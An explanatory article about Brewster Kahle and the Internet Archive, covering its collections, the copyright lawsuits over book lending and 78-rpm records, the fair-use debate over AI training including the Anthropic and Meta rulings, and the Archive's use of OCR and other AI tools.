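# Brewster Kahle and the Internet Archive on AI, libraries and open access

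## Who is Brewster Kahle, and what is the Internet Archive?

Brewster Kahle is an American computer engineer who in 1996 founded the Internet Archive, a nonprofit digital library in San Francisco. The Archive collects web pages, books, sound recordings, television and software and offers free access to them online. Its stated aim is "universal access to all knowledge". Most people encounter it through the Wayback Machine, which lets the public view saved copies of web pages, many of which have since changed or disappeared. Kahle still runs the organization, and his title is digital librarian.

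### From AI to libraries

Kahle started out in artificial intelligence, which he studied at MIT under Marvin Minsky, one of the field's pioneers, and Danny Hillis. In 1983 he joined Thinking Machines, a supercomputer maker. He was lead engineer of its Connection Machine, according to *Brewster Kahle*, the Computer History Museum's profile of him as a 2026 Fellow. The Connection Machine was a "massively parallel" computer, which handled huge sets of data by running many processors at the same time.

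The museum's profile describes the machine as in effect a hardware prototype for a "library of everything", an idea Kahle has had since he was a student. In *Brewster Kahle Is a Creative Force* (Mooney, 2026), an interview for the Canadian news site The Tyee, he recalls that a college friend asked him in 1980, as an idealist and a technologist, to name a future that his technology would make better. He could think of only two answers, protecting people's privacy and building the library. He tried privacy first but could not work out how to do it cheaply enough, so he turned to the library, his "Plan B".

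At Thinking Machines he also developed WAIS (Wide Area Information Server), a forerunner of the World Wide Web that let people search collections of text on distant computers. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Brewster Kahle* describes it as the Internet's first publishing system. The IT History Society's *Brewster Kahle* reports that he and a partner, Bruce Gilliat, founded WAIS Inc. in 1992 and sold it to AOL in 1995. In 1996 they started Alexa Internet, which cataloged the web and analyzed its traffic, and in 1999 they sold it to Amazon for $250 million, according to Mooney. Kahle also founded the Archive in 1996. By then he had spent more than a decade working on machines that search large bodies of text, which is consistent with his present view that software should be free to read library collections.

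### What the Archive holds and does

The Archive has its headquarters in a former Christian Science church. Kahle's organization picked it for the columns, writes Hew-Low (2026), in *My Journey Through San Francisco's Internet Archive*, because they recall the Library of Alexandria; he calls the whole project "Alexandria 2.0". Some of the servers stand inside the building. Edwards (2026), who manages the Archive's infrastructure, gives these figures for the collections:

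| Collection | Size |
|---|---|
| Saved web pages | 1 trillion |
| Texts of all kinds | 56 million |
| Books digitized, in 22 scanning centers | 8.4 million |
| Broadcast news programs | 3.3 million |
| Other films and videos | 11.5 million |
| Audio items | 13 million |
| Software titles | 1.3 million |

Together they come to more than 210 petabytes of unique data (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and the total grows by around 20 percent a year.

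The oldest part of the Archive's collection is its web pages, which it has saved since 1996. It opened the Wayback Machine to the public in October 2001, according to Cybercultural's *2001* (2025). The number of saved pages passed one trillion in October 2025, according to the Internet Archive's *One Trillion Web Pages Archived* (2025). Kahle says the average life of a web page is 100 days, which is why the Archive captures about 800 million pages every day.

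The Archive saves web pages using crawlers, programs that visit pages automatically and copy them. Sandlin (2026), in *Help save Internet Archive's Wayback Machine by signing this petition*, names the Archive's own crawler as ia_archiverbot. A site's owner can list pages that crawlers should not visit in a file called robots.txt, but obeying the file is voluntary. Many news publishers now block the Archive's crawler outright because, according to Techdirt's *wayback machine* page, they fear that AI companies will take their articles from the saved copies.

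Other institutions do much of the Archive's collecting. More than 1,300 libraries, archives and museums in 40 countries build their own web collections through Archive-It, a program the Archive runs for them, according to Gazetteer SF's *Brewster Kahle's Memory Palace*. Wikipedia also depends on the Archive, which has replaced more than 28 million dead links there with working ones. Most of those links were in citations that nobody could otherwise check.

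Kahle told Mooney that the US organization needs about $30 million a year. A third comes from libraries and museums that pay for web collecting and scanning, a third from foundations and large individual donors, and the rest from public donations that average $10. Internet Archive Europe dates from 2004 and Internet Archive Canada from 2006. Kahle insists that these are separate libraries, not branches, so that a copy of the record survives if one of them is harmed.

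In July 2025, Senator Alex Padilla of California designated the Internet Archive a federal depository library (Internet Archive, 2025). It joined a network of over 1,100 libraries that keep US government documents and make them available to the public, according to Price (2025) in *SF-Based Internet Archive is Now a Federal Depository Library*. Some institutions qualify by law. Members of Congress can name others in their own state or district if there is a vacancy, according to the Archive's help pages.

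People can read only a small fraction of the collection's 210 petabytes, so much of its value depends on machine reading, the analysis of texts, images or recordings by software. A scientist who wants every mention of salmon in decades of scanned river surveys needs a program to go through the pages first. Training is an extreme form of machine reading, in which a developer adjusts an AI model by running large amounts of text or other data through it. A developer might run a million old books through a language model so that it gets better at predicting the next word.

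Software has to copy a work to read it, and many of the works are under copyright. In the United States, the main legal defense for such copying is fair use, which allows some copying without permission. A standard example is a critic quoting a paragraph of a novel to attack it. Courts judge fair use case by case on four factors, including the purpose of the use and its effect on the market. The Archive lost when it relied on fair use to defend its book lending.

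### The publishers' lawsuit

The Internet Archive began lending scanned books in 2011. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in *Hachette Book Group, Inc. v. Internet Archive* (2024), the Archive scanned print books, kept the paper copies in storage and lent out the scans through its site, the Open Library. For most of the program's life it followed controlled digital lending, in which a library lends scans of a print book it owns to no more readers at once than it has copies. If the Archive had two paper copies in storage, two people could borrow the scan for up to fourteen days and a third had to wait. In 2018 the Archive loosened this limit. Other libraries could send in catalogs of books they held but did not circulate, and the Archive allowed one more loan of a title at a time for each library that had it.

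Libraries had a reason to like this. A library that buys a printed book can lend it until it falls apart, but publishers only license e-books to libraries. By 2019 Hachette, Penguin Random House and HarperCollins had all stopped offering public libraries licenses with no end date. Hachette's licenses expired after two years, and HarperCollins sold one that expired after 26 loans. Some licenses cost more than the printed book.

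Publishers and authors had disliked the Archive's lending for years, but Publishers Weekly (2024) dates the threat of a lawsuit to March 2020. The pandemic had closed schools and libraries, and that month the Archive announced a "National Emergency Library" and lifted its loan limits, letting up to 10,000 people borrow the same scan at once. Hachette, HarperCollins, Wiley and Penguin Random House sued on June 1, and the Archive restored the limits on June 16. Kahle, however, told Mooney that the Archive's work linking Wikipedia's citations to the right page of a scanned book was "part of why we got sued". The timing fits the Publishers Weekly account better, although the suit challenged the whole lending program and not just the twelve weeks without limits.

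The publishers based their case on their exclusive rights, obtained from the authors, to issue the 127 books in the suit in print and as e-books. Anyone could buy all 127 as e-books, and libraries could license them. The Archive had paid no license fee for any of them, and it had pitched its scans to libraries with the line "You Don't Have to Buy it Again!" The novelist Sandra Cisneros told the court that royalties would have to support her in old age. She compared finding her books on the site to seeing her stolen possessions in a pawn shop.

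A district court ruled for the publishers in 2023, and on September 4, 2024 the appeals court agreed, finding for them on all four factors. The first factor is the purpose of the use, and the main test is whether the copying is "transformative," meaning that it adds something new or serves a different purpose from the original. The judges found that scanning a book and lending the scan for people to read is not transformative. They disagreed with the lower court that the lending was commercial, because the Archive charges nothing and its income from donations is only loosely connected to the loans. The second factor, the nature of the work, rarely decides a case. The third, how much of the work is used, went against the Archive because readers got entire books.

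The two sides fought over evidence on the fourth factor, harm to the market. Rasmus Jørgensen, an expert for the Archive, reasoned that if free loans were replacing sales, then sales should have risen once the emergency library closed. Instead, Hachette's print sales of the disputed titles fell by 21 percent and its e-book sales by 29 percent. The judges understandably gave this little weight, since e-book demand had surged during the lockdowns and was already falling as public places reopened.

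The publishers offered no sales data showing harm, and the Second Circuit did not ask for any. It held that whoever claims fair use has to prove that the copying does no harm, and it took as self-evident that few people would keep paying for books they could get for free. This is the most debatable step in the ruling. A year earlier, in a case about technical standards that a nonprofit had posted online, another federal appeals court had counted the plaintiffs' lack of figures against them. The Second Circuit answered that standards, unlike novels, go out of date, so buyers still need the new edition from the publisher.

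The judges accepted that license fees may burden libraries and that wider access to knowledge generally does good. But they held that Congress had already balanced these interests in the Copyright Act, and that authors would have little reason to write if anyone could hand out their books for free.

The opinion contrasted the Internet Archive's copying with earlier cases in which the same court had allowed Google and the university-backed digital library HathiTrust to scan whole copyrighted books without permission. Those scans fed search tools, and the public saw only snippets or a list of page numbers. The court had accepted copying whole books so that software could search them, but it rejected the Archive's copying, which let people read them. Whether training an AI model should be treated like those search tools is a separate and disputed question.

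The case ended in December 2024 without review by the Supreme Court. Gazetteer SF counts more than 500,000 books removed from the site as a result. In an Ars Technica interview quoted by PC Gamer, Kahle said that the Archive survived but the suit "wiped out the library", and that "the world became stupider". "Wiped out" overstates how many books were lost. The appeals court put the number of copyrighted books on the site at over 3.2 million, so roughly a sixth of them were removed, and the court order covered only titles that publishers also license electronically. But the Archive did have to stop lending books that publishers still find worth selling, which presumably include many of the ones readers most want.

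### The record companies' lawsuit

Universal, Sony and other record companies filed the second suit in August 2023, within days of the district court's final judgment in the first. They objected to the Great 78 Project, which puts digital copies of donated 78-rpm records, the brittle shellac discs of the 1890s to the 1950s, online. Music Business Worldwide's *Labels settle copyright lawsuit against Internet Archive over streaming of vintage vinyl* summarizes the dispute. The labels called the project an "illegal record store" and listed 2,749 recordings that they owned, including Bing Crosby's "White Christmas" and Chuck Berry's "Roll Over Beethoven". The Archive again argued fair use and said it was saving the records for future generations to study. That defense is strong for an obscure disc that survives in a handful of copies, but much weaker for "White Christmas", which is in no danger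 of being lost.

The record labels' claims were large enough to close the Archive. Fortune (2023) put the first at $372 million. The labels later sought $621 million, according to a San Francisco Chronicle report quoted in beSpacific's *Internet Archive and Universal Music Group Settle Copyright Battle*. That is about twenty times what the Archive spends in a year. On September 15, 2025, the two sides told the court they had settled. The terms are confidential, and no judge ruled on the fair use defense. Edwards counts 187,000 78-rpm recordings in the Archive's collection in 2026, while Fortune reported more than 400,000 before the settlement. The Archive may have taken recordings down, or it may just be counting discs now instead of sides. Both parties have said they will not comment.

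Kahle sees the two cases as new examples of the powerful destroying libraries, as he says they always have. "It used to be king and church; now it's corporations and governments," he told Gazetteer SF. He worries less about lawsuits than about licenses, which he says are "structurally destroying the library system". The appeals court's description of e-book terms partly supports him, since a library cannot preserve a book that it has to rent again every two years. But the court also noted that over 93 percent of public libraries lend e-books and that these loans rose steeply between 2010 and 2020, which does not suggest a system in collapse. Kahle wants governments to fund libraries and to protect their right to collect, preserve and lend digital works. He supports AI, but he distrusts large companies there too and does not want the result to be "just a few gigantic winners".

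## Why does the Archive want machines to be free to read, and would that curb or help the largest AI companies?

The Internet Archive thinks US law already allows software to read copyrighted works and that Congress should leave the law as it is. In the first half of 2023, it took part in a public session at the U.S. Copyright Office, which advises Congress on copyright. Afterwards, the Internet Archive (2023) wrote that it was sensible and lawful "to let the robots read".

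The Archive's main practical reason was the number of copyright owners. Copyright covers almost anything a person writes, without registration, so the text of the open web belongs to millions or even billions of people. No developer could identify them all, let alone negotiate with each. Many of them are not asking for money either. Wikipedia's editors let anyone reuse their work, and the Archive complained that the industry groups demanding payment do not usually represent such people. This argument is convincing for blog posts and forum comments, but less so for a recent novel, because a developer can find the publisher's name on the title page.

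### What the Archive told the Copyright Office

In October 2023, the Internet Archive argued in comments on the Copyright Office's study of AI that existing law is adequate because copyright has adapted to new technology since its earliest days. It added that courts had already applied fair use to machine learning and to text mining, in which software looks for patterns across many documents. It then gave three principles for judging any new rules.

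The Archive first argues that governments should look at AI as a whole and not regulate it through copyright alone. AI may disrupt many professions, and a new right to license fees might help novelists but wouldn't help accountants. The Archive also thinks that new licensing markets could worsen inequality, surveillance and the monopolies of "Big Tech and Big Media". Small labs often can't buy the licenses that large AI companies can get from large publishers.

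The second principle is that new rules must not reduce the public's access to knowledge. The Archive relied on the 2015 Google Books decision, in which the appeals court named the public as copyright's "ultimate, primary intended beneficiary". If a proposal would reduce access, the Archive wants lawmakers to reject it or add exceptions.

The third is that libraries must be able to keep giving people reliable sources and also offer them generative AI tools. This goes beyond machine reading, because a library that lets the public use a model trained on its books is also providing something made from those books.

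The Archive also warned that badly drafted transparency rules could discourage AI companies from revealing their sources. Such rules could also burden libraries. The CLEAR Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would require anyone who trains or releases a generative model to submit a detailed summary of each copyrighted work in the training data. Its definitions are broad enough to cover a university library that builds a model for research, which would have far fewer lawyers than Google to help it comply.

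### Is training a "nonconsumptive" use?

In its comments, the Archive agreed with the Library Copyright Alliance that "nonconsumptive uses" of works for training will generally be fair use. A use is nonconsumptive if software analyzes the work and nobody reads it. For example, a program that counts how often "whale" appears in the novels of each decade has to copy every novel, but it doesn't give anyone a novel to read for free.

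The Library Copyright Alliance, which speaks for the American Library Association and the Association of Research Libraries, calls such uses "non-expressive" in *US Copyright Act Can Address AI without Amendment*. It relies on the HathiTrust and Google rulings, which the Second Circuit contrasted with the Archive's book lending. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts in a book, so on this view a program that extracts only facts and statistics takes nothing the author owns.

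In its July principles, the Library Copyright Alliance (2023) argued that developers train a large language model on tens or hundreds of millions of works, so each one contributes a negligible amount and paying for it is "neither appropriate nor feasible". Owners who object can use technical means such as robots.txt to keep crawlers away. The Alliance would instead hold developers to account for a model's output. If that output is substantially similar to the protected expression in a work the model was trained on, the copyright owner can sue both the AI provider and the user who prompted it.

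The point about negligible contributions is true of any one novel but not of novels as a whole, since a developer could hardly do without them. Robots.txt is also little use to a novelist whose book is on a pirate site.

The Archive's own OCR and search fit easily within "nonconsumptive" use, but a commercial chatbot is a much harder case. The copyright lawyer Jacqueline Charlesworth (2025) argues that the earlier technology cases depended on the copier not trying to profit from authors' creative expression, whereas developers of generative AI do try to profit from it. A search index uses a novelist's sentences only to report which page a word is on, while a language model is trained on them to write more. Charlesworth adds that models sometimes reproduce works from their training data, and that some also fetch and copy web pages on the spot to answer a question.

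### What officials and judges have said since

In a draft report of May 2025, the Copyright Office did not accept that training is generally fair use, and instead placed different uses along a spectrum. It said noncommercial research is likely to be fair if the model's output doesn't reproduce parts of the works. Copying from pirate sites to generate competing material is unlikely to be fair, it said, at least where licenses are reasonably available. The Office therefore agreed with the Archive about much of what libraries do, but disagreed about some of what companies do.

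The report also treated lost license fees as a possible harm to authors. Techdirt's *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use* objects that nobody owes a fee for a fair use, so no income is lost. It also predicts that a licensing system would make major media companies much more powerful. The Internet Archive warned on its blog around this time that recent writings about generative AI could undermine fair use for libraries too.

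A month later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued the first major ruling on training a language model with books. The writers Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson had sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to the court's *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic had downloaded millions of books from pirate sites. It had also bought printed books, torn off the bindings and scanned the pages.

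Judge William Alsup treated these acts separately. The official summary, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, gives the results:

| What Anthropic did | Fair use? |
|---|---|
| Trained language models on the books | Yes |
| Scanned books it had bought, to keep in a digital library | Yes, because the scans replaced the paper copies and it did not redistribute them |
| Kept pirated copies in that library | No, on all four factors |

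The authors had argued that training would lead to an explosion of books competing with theirs. Judge Alsup assumed that it would, but said their complaint was no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. Two days later Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same district, gave the argument much more weight. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, he wrote that generative AI could flood the market with work that takes a tiny fraction of the usual time and creativity, and that training without permission will therefore be illegal in most cases. Meta still won, because the plaintiffs had not produced evidence of that harm. Bruni (2026), in *Training on Trial*, counts both decisions as holding that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. That is right about the results, but the reasoning in *Kadrey* also shows future plaintiffs how they could win.

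The question is far from settled. Authors Alliance's *AI Class Action Litigation Update* (2026) counted 75 AI copyright suits since 2022. The *Bartz* case ended in a settlement, so no appeals court reviewed Judge Alsup's reasoning. In February 2025 another judge had ruled against Ross, a company that trained a legal search tool on summaries from its competitor Westlaw. Ross appealed. Katherine Klosek, director of information policy at the Association of Research Libraries, reports that the association filed a brief in the appeal that leans toward fair use. The New York Times and OpenAI were still fighting over fair use in 2026.

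The Library Copyright Alliance said again in its *Statement on Copyright and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that existing law is adequate. Klosek and McColgan report that the White House's 2026 framework on AI is in line with the Alliance's position on training.

### A win for libraries?

The Archive welcomed the *Bartz* ruling within a week, saying in *A Win for Fair Use Is a Win for Libraries* (2025) that the decision strengthens the legal basis for making books searchable, training AI and preserving web pages. If a company may scan books and train AI for profit, a nonprofit should have an even better claim to fair use.

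But the ruling does not help with book lending. Two readers asked under the post whether the books the Archive had removed would now come back. Judge Alsup's reasoning offers little support for that, because he allowed the scans on the basis that Anthropic did not share them with anyone.

Even the part about scanning may not last. In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild objects that Judge Alsup overlooked earlier rulings that changing a work's format is not transformative. One of them is *Hachette v. Internet Archive*, which the Archive lost, so authors can cite that case against the ruling the Archive is celebrating.

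The Archive criticized one part of the ruling. The judge counted it in Anthropic's favor that the company destroyed each printed book it scanned, because this left it with only one copy. The Archive, which keeps the printed books it scans, called this condition potentially harmful if courts apply it broadly to libraries. The rule is strange for a library because a library's job is to preserve the original.

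The problem has since become more concrete. Landymore (2026), in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*, reports that AI companies are quietly buying rare books, scanning them and destroying them, even when almost no other copies exist. The public loses nothing when a common paperback is pulped, but destroying a rare book may leave the company with the only convenient copy. If the book is still under copyright, sharing the scan would also weaken the company's defense, because Judge Alsup relied on the fact that Anthropic hadn't shared its scans. The Archive's 2025 comment was about the legal condition, not this trade, but a private company holding the last copy of a book is close to what Kahle fears.

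### Kahle's warning about settlements

Kahle told Mooney that he wants AI to be "a game with many winners". He thinks the lawsuits are making that less likely. Only the largest companies can afford to fight them for years, and if those companies settle privately, he expects creators, the public and start-ups to be worse off.

He has linked to Authors Alliance's *What Happens if the AI Copyright Class Actions Settle?* (2025), which explains how this could happen. The Alliance is a nonprofit for authors who want their work to be widely read. In a class action, a few authors sue on behalf of everyone in the same position, and a settlement binds everyone who doesn't opt out. An AI company can therefore settle with a huge number of copyright owners in one deal, which it could never do by negotiating with each. A settlement protects only the company that pays, whereas a ruling that training is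 fair use helps every developer. The Alliance suggests that a rich company may even prefer to leave the law unclear, since that amounts to "pulling up the ladder".

The precedent is Google Books. Authors and publishers sued Google for scanning millions of library books, and the two sides negotiated a settlement. Google would have paid $34.5 million for a registry to track down copyright owners, and in return it could have sold access to millions of books. These included orphan works, books whose owners nobody can find. A competitor could not have made the same deal, because it could not have found those owners to ask permission. Hundreds of authors and academics objected, and the Justice Department raised antitrust concerns.

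A court rejected the settlement in 2011 as overreaching, and readers lost a chance to access many forgotten books. But Google later won the case on fair use, and anyone else who wants to build a similar search tool can rely on that ruling.

### Does Anthropic's settlement bear him out?

Anthropic agreed to settle in August 2025, two months after the ruling. It promised to pay at least $1.5 billion and to destroy the pirated files once its legal duties to preserve them end. *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), from the authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser, puts the payment at about $3,000 per work. At that rate, the payment for 500,000 works comes to $1.5 billion, about 50 times the Archive's annual budget of about $30 million.

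The $3,000 is compensation for past copying, not the price of a license, so it supports Kahle's point less than it seems to. The authors gave up claims only for what Anthropic did up to August 25, 2025. The agreement does not license future training, which makes it very different from the Google deal. Anthropic has to rely on fair use or buy licenses for its later models, like any start-up.

A start-up that follows Judge Alsup's ruling can also avoid the bill. McDonagh, a legal scholar quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic settlement with authors may be the first domino to fall* (2025), said Anthropic could have bought the 7 million books and trained on them lawfully. At an assumed $15 a copy, they would have cost $105 million before scanning. The 500,000 works in the settlement alone would have cost $7.5 million, a quarter of the Archive's yearly budget and an amount a well-funded start-up could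 afford.

But another court may disagree with Judge Alsup. Damages can reach $150,000 per work, so the theoretical maximum for 500,000 books is $75 billion. Few start-ups could persuade investors to accept even a small chance of losing that much. Kahle is right that legal uncertainty favors the rich, but the risk of losing in court contributes more to that advantage than the terms of this settlement do.

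Others share his concern. Dan Cohen notes in his newsletter, Humane Ingenuity, that Anthropic raised $13 billion at about the time of the settlement, more than eight times what it owed the authors. He expects such payments to become a minor cost of business for the largest companies and to keep others out. Patently-O's *Anthropic Settles the Authors' Class Action on Training Data* (2025) also argues that large upfront payments favor incumbents, but it proposes that Congress create a license for training data that every developer could use, perhaps with a way for authors to opt out. The Archive resists this kind of remedy. If the fee depended on revenue, a small lab would pay little. Somebody would still have to find the owners, though, and Authors Alliance points out that no complete register of book rights exists.

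The settlement left many creators better off than a complete victory for Anthropic would have. In *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, Wolters Kluwer expected lawyers to take a quarter of the money, which would leave about $2,250 per work. Judge Alsup's ruling on training would have given authors nothing.

### Who gains if training is free?

A frequent donor to the Archive, commenting on its 2023 post, wrote that generative AI is already the product of wholesale scraping by the biggest corporations or by start-ups they fund, so it made no sense to say that stricter rules would benefit those companies. The trade groups for publishers and authors were angrier. In its *Reply Comments* (2023), the Association of American Publishers accused companies worth billions of wanting their material for free while keeping the profits, and the Authors Guild (2023) called the practice "mass-scale infringement".

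More supporters protested when the Archive praised the *Bartz* ruling in a post. One argued that libraries were already safe and did not need Anthropic to win. A monthly donor said the post was no reason to keep donating.

The Archive's best reply is that license fees would not hold back the largest companies. Cohen cites a forecast of more than $300 billion in capital spending on AI in 2025, and $1.5 billion is half a percent of that. Authors Alliance adds that most big AI companies have shown they are willing to pay for licenses. A fee too small to matter to them could still stop a university lab.

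This works as an argument against using copyright to break up Big Tech, but it does not show that free training would break it up. A start-up with free books still lacks the data centers, and the companies that train the most save the most when they don't have to pay authors. Free reading probably helps small developers somewhat, does little to curb the largest companies, and leaves authors with the cost. Kahle does not rely on free reading alone. He told Mooney that AI tools need to be "married with a set of policies", and he has proposed a public AI lab.

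Besides money, licensing would give authors some control over how AI companies use their work. Umair Kazi of the Authors Guild says in WNYC's *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that a license can allow training but forbid a chatbot to produce summaries or sequels. He concedes that such deals are still rare while the big companies are in court.

Lawmakers could also treat libraries and companies differently. The European Union lets developers train on copyrighted works but lets owners opt out of commercial uses. Britain has an exception for noncommercial text mining, which the Internet Archive (2025) asked the government to keep. But it complained that the rule is wasteful, because a library that scans a book for one project has to scan it again for the next. An exception that let libraries reuse and share their scans would meet most of their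 needs without giving anything to OpenAI or Google. Kahle also wants commercial start-ups to build on library collections, and this exception would not cover them.

The Our Future Memory campaign takes this narrower route, asking governments to guarantee libraries, archives and museums the right to collect and preserve digital material, give controlled access to it and share it with each other. Klosek lists the American Library Association and the International Federation of Library Associations among the signatories. The signatories also want protection from predatory contracts. Such protection could matter as much for machine reading as any ruling on fair use, because research libraries rent many of their journals and e-books, and a license can forbid text mining that copyright law would allow.

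## How does the Archive use AI, and what would Kahle build with it?

The Internet Archive mostly uses AI for routine library work, such as turning pictures of pages into text and helping staff describe what they have scanned. Kahle told Mooney that the Archive is "way into AI". He would also like to set up a public AI lab, where many libraries would pool their collections for researchers.

### From a page to a search result

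When the Archive scans a book, each photograph shows a bit more than the page, so scanning staff used to mark the page's edges by hand. The Archive then trained its own machine learning model to suggest the edges, which doubled the speed of the work. Drini Cami, a developer at Open Library, an Archive project, described this and several other tools at the Archive's annual celebration in October 2023, according to the Internet Archive.

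The next step is optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of a page into searchable text. For years the Archive used the commercial program ABBYY FineReader. In 2020 it asked its blog readers for help with 19th-century documents, because it needed better OCR and a way to split pages into columns and articles. The post drew over 50 comments, and the suggestions persuaded Kahle to switch to Tesseract, a free open-source program. *OCR at the Internet Archive with Tesseract and hOCR* (Wajer, 2020) reports that the Archive completed the switch near the end of that year.

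Tesseract was once less accurate than the commercial software, but Kahle wrote in the Internet Archive's *FOSS wins again* (2020) that it was now "just as good". It uses an LSTM (long short-term memory), a kind of neural network that processes a line of print as a sequence, using earlier letters to help recognize the next. It also reads Fraktur, the heavy black-letter type of many old German books. The Archive could not process Fraktur before, so nobody could have searched the novel's text under the old system.

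Tesseract needs a language setting for each book, which normally comes from the catalog record. If the record doesn't give a usable language, the software identifies the script, makes a rough first pass, infers the language from the result and then processes the whole book again. Wajer warns that some results are unusable, especially for scripts that Tesseract does not support. The wrong settings can also cause subtle errors. Old books often print a long "s" that looks like an "f", so "sat" can come out as "fat", which a spelling checker will not flag.

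The software saves its results in an open format called hOCR, which records each word with its position on the page and a confidence score. The Archive uses this file to make a plain-text version for its search engine and a PDF with an invisible layer of text over the picture. Someone who searches the novel for "Schiff" is searching the plain text, and the stored position lets the Archive show where the word is on the page.

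When the Archive chose Tesseract, it said it would monitor alternatives. Since Wajer last updated the documentation in February 2023, general-purpose AI models have become able to read page images directly.

### How good is the text?

A small error rate for characters means a larger one for whole words. Suppose the software gets 99 percent of characters right and its errors are independent. It would get all of a five-letter word right about 95 percent of the time (0.99 to the fifth power), so a search for "whale" would miss about one in twenty of the places where the word appears. A search for a ten-letter surname would miss nearly one in ten. Real errors tend to cluster on blurred or damaged pages, so the same error rate would usually spoil fewer words, but it could make some pages almost impossible to search.

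This is only arithmetic, and neither Kahle's post nor Wajer's documentation gives a measured accuracy rate. The Biodiversity Heritage Library, which puts natural history books online and relies on the Archive for its OCR, published a small comparison in *OCR Improvements* (July 2022). Its staff ran a spelling checker over the old and new OCR text of a 1955 volume, and the number of flagged words fell from 2,357 to 1,639, or about 30 percent. The checker also flags correct names, such as the peach variety "Redhaven", so these counts are not error rates.

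The staff then counted the scientific names of species and genera that software could find in the text. In the 1955 volume, the number rose from 20 to 38. In ten other randomly chosen volumes, the counts rose by about 17 percent overall, though one volume did not improve. Some of the new names were false matches, so the real gain is smaller. Still, a biologist looking for old sightings of a plant would find some that the previous software had missed.

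Text-recognition software can get the letters right but read them in the wrong order. Kahle illustrated the switch to Tesseract with an 1847 issue of Frederick Douglass's anti-slavery newspaper, and a reader pointed out that the text ran straight across the columns. One line began with "We give Mr. Nell's report" and then jumped into the middle of a sentence in the next column. The Archive replied that Tesseract had failed to separate the columns. A search for a single word would still work on that page, but a search for a phrase might not, and a language model trained on it would learn from scrambled sentences.

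Most of the Archive's older texts have not been processed with Tesseract, its newer text-recognition software. The Archive decided against running it on all 35 million text items it held in 2022 because that would have taken several years. The Biodiversity Heritage Library thought the improvement was worth the wait for its own books and planned to redo about 120,000 of them at around 100 a day, which would take more than three years. Historians who compare word counts across the Archive's books may therefore mistake a change of software for a change in the language unless they check which program processed each one. The Archive records this in each item's metadata.

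Human corrections could help, since people can train Tesseract on corrected text. Volunteers at Wikisource and similar projects already proofread scanned books, but a reader complained under Kahle's post that each correction fixes only one book, and the Archive scans the next one with the same errors. Kahle replied that the Archive had no good way to use the corrections yet. It had started doing so only for Balinese palm-leaf manuscripts, for which it had 17,000 hand-typed pages.

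### Catalog records and recordings

In 2023 the Archive's engineers tested a tool that pulls key details out of a digitized book, so that librarians can match the scan to an existing catalog record. The tool was meant to reduce a backlog of books with very little metadata. AI also helps staff write descriptions of magazines and newspapers, and Cami said it had cut the time per item from 40 minutes to 10.

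That saves a lot of time, but it doesn't show that the records are accurate. A wrong date or title can keep people from finding a magazine, so the ten minutes need to include some checking. Librarians could never check every record by hand, though. Cami also said that since 2021 the Archive had made 14 million books, documents, microfiche and other records discoverable, in over 100 languages.

The Internet Archive wrote in 2023 that LSTM software had significantly improved its digitization of government documents, and that AI tools had helped it improve its collection of 78-rpm records. It gave no figures for either.

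The Archive has also experimented with less routine uses. At one of its hackathons, a volunteer built an AI agent that searched the web for claims about AI and produced nearly 23,000 of them from 500 references. At one minute per claim, a person would need about ten working weeks to check them all.

### Tools for outside researchers

In 2023 the Archive launched the Archives Research Compute Hub (ARCH), a service that turns collections of saved web pages into datasets. For example, a researcher can get all the text in a collection, or a map of which sites link to which. The Archive also offered five organizations with small budgets a year's access and training.

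Daniel van Strien, a librarian at the AI company Hugging Face, described on the Archive's blog how he used such data to search images from a collection of artists' websites. He ran the images through CLIP, a free model that turns pictures and words into lists of numbers. A picture and the words that describe it get similar numbers, so a search for "landscape photograph" brings up pictures of trees and sky even if nobody has labeled them. He said the search wasn't perfect, but it helped him explore a collection that is hard to go through by hand.

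### Kahle's public AI lab

Kahle's proposed lab would do this sort of work on a larger scale. He presented the idea in a talk for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies. According to the institute's *AI Opportunity @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop*, the lab would bring researchers and research libraries together to work on important problems, starting with climate change. Libraries would contribute government documents, public web pages and "gray literature", reports that agencies and other bodies publish outside journals and bookshops.

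Climate research is a sensible place to start because much of the evidence about past conditions is in old reports that few people read, and hardly any of it competes with books that publishers are trying to sell. Kahle gave Mooney the examples of river surveys and decades of fish studies, which he thinks AI can bring to life. He also wants the lab to preserve metadata, because a water temperature from 1950 is of little use to a scientist without the name of the river.

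The lab would need GPUs (the chips that run most AI), people who know how to use them, and climate researchers who can say which questions are worth asking. Kahle expects the participating organizations to contribute resources. In 2020 he estimated that GPUs might also make the Archive's routine OCR and PDF production ten times faster.

Rights are a harder problem than the choice of topic suggests. US federal documents are generally free of copyright, but Canada's government holds copyright in its publications, and most web pages are under copyright. The Archive and the UC Berkeley Library studied cross-border text mining and found that legal uncertainty hinders American researchers, and that license agreements often matter more than copyright law. A lab with libraries from several countries would have to deal with these issues before scientists could use it.

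Kahle wants many such projects rather than just one lab, which is what he means by "a game with many winners". The Archive has digitized material from about 300 Canadian institutions, and he told Mooney that he would like them all to use AI on their own collections. He fears that Canadians will otherwise have to rely on American or Chinese giants.

Van Strien's experiment partly supports Kahle, because it shows that a small team can do useful work without training a large model. Libraries can run CLIP and Tesseract themselves, and nobody can easily take the programs away, which is an advantage over renting a chatbot. But OpenAI made CLIP and Google has sponsored Tesseract, so libraries still depend on large companies to keep releasing such tools for free.

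Kahle returned to the subject in a September 2026 conversation with Stephen Wyber of the International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA). According to Future Knowledge's *The Internet Archive at 30*, they discussed how libraries can work together and use AI without giving up their role as stewards of knowledge.

### Checking answers against books

Part of that role is to let people check what they are told. Kahle told Mooney that critical thinking depends on being able to "compare and contrast" sources. He worries that this is becoming harder because publishers can change an e-book or an online article at any time. A library's copy stays the same. The Archive links Wikipedia to scanned books so that readers can check what they read against a stable copy.

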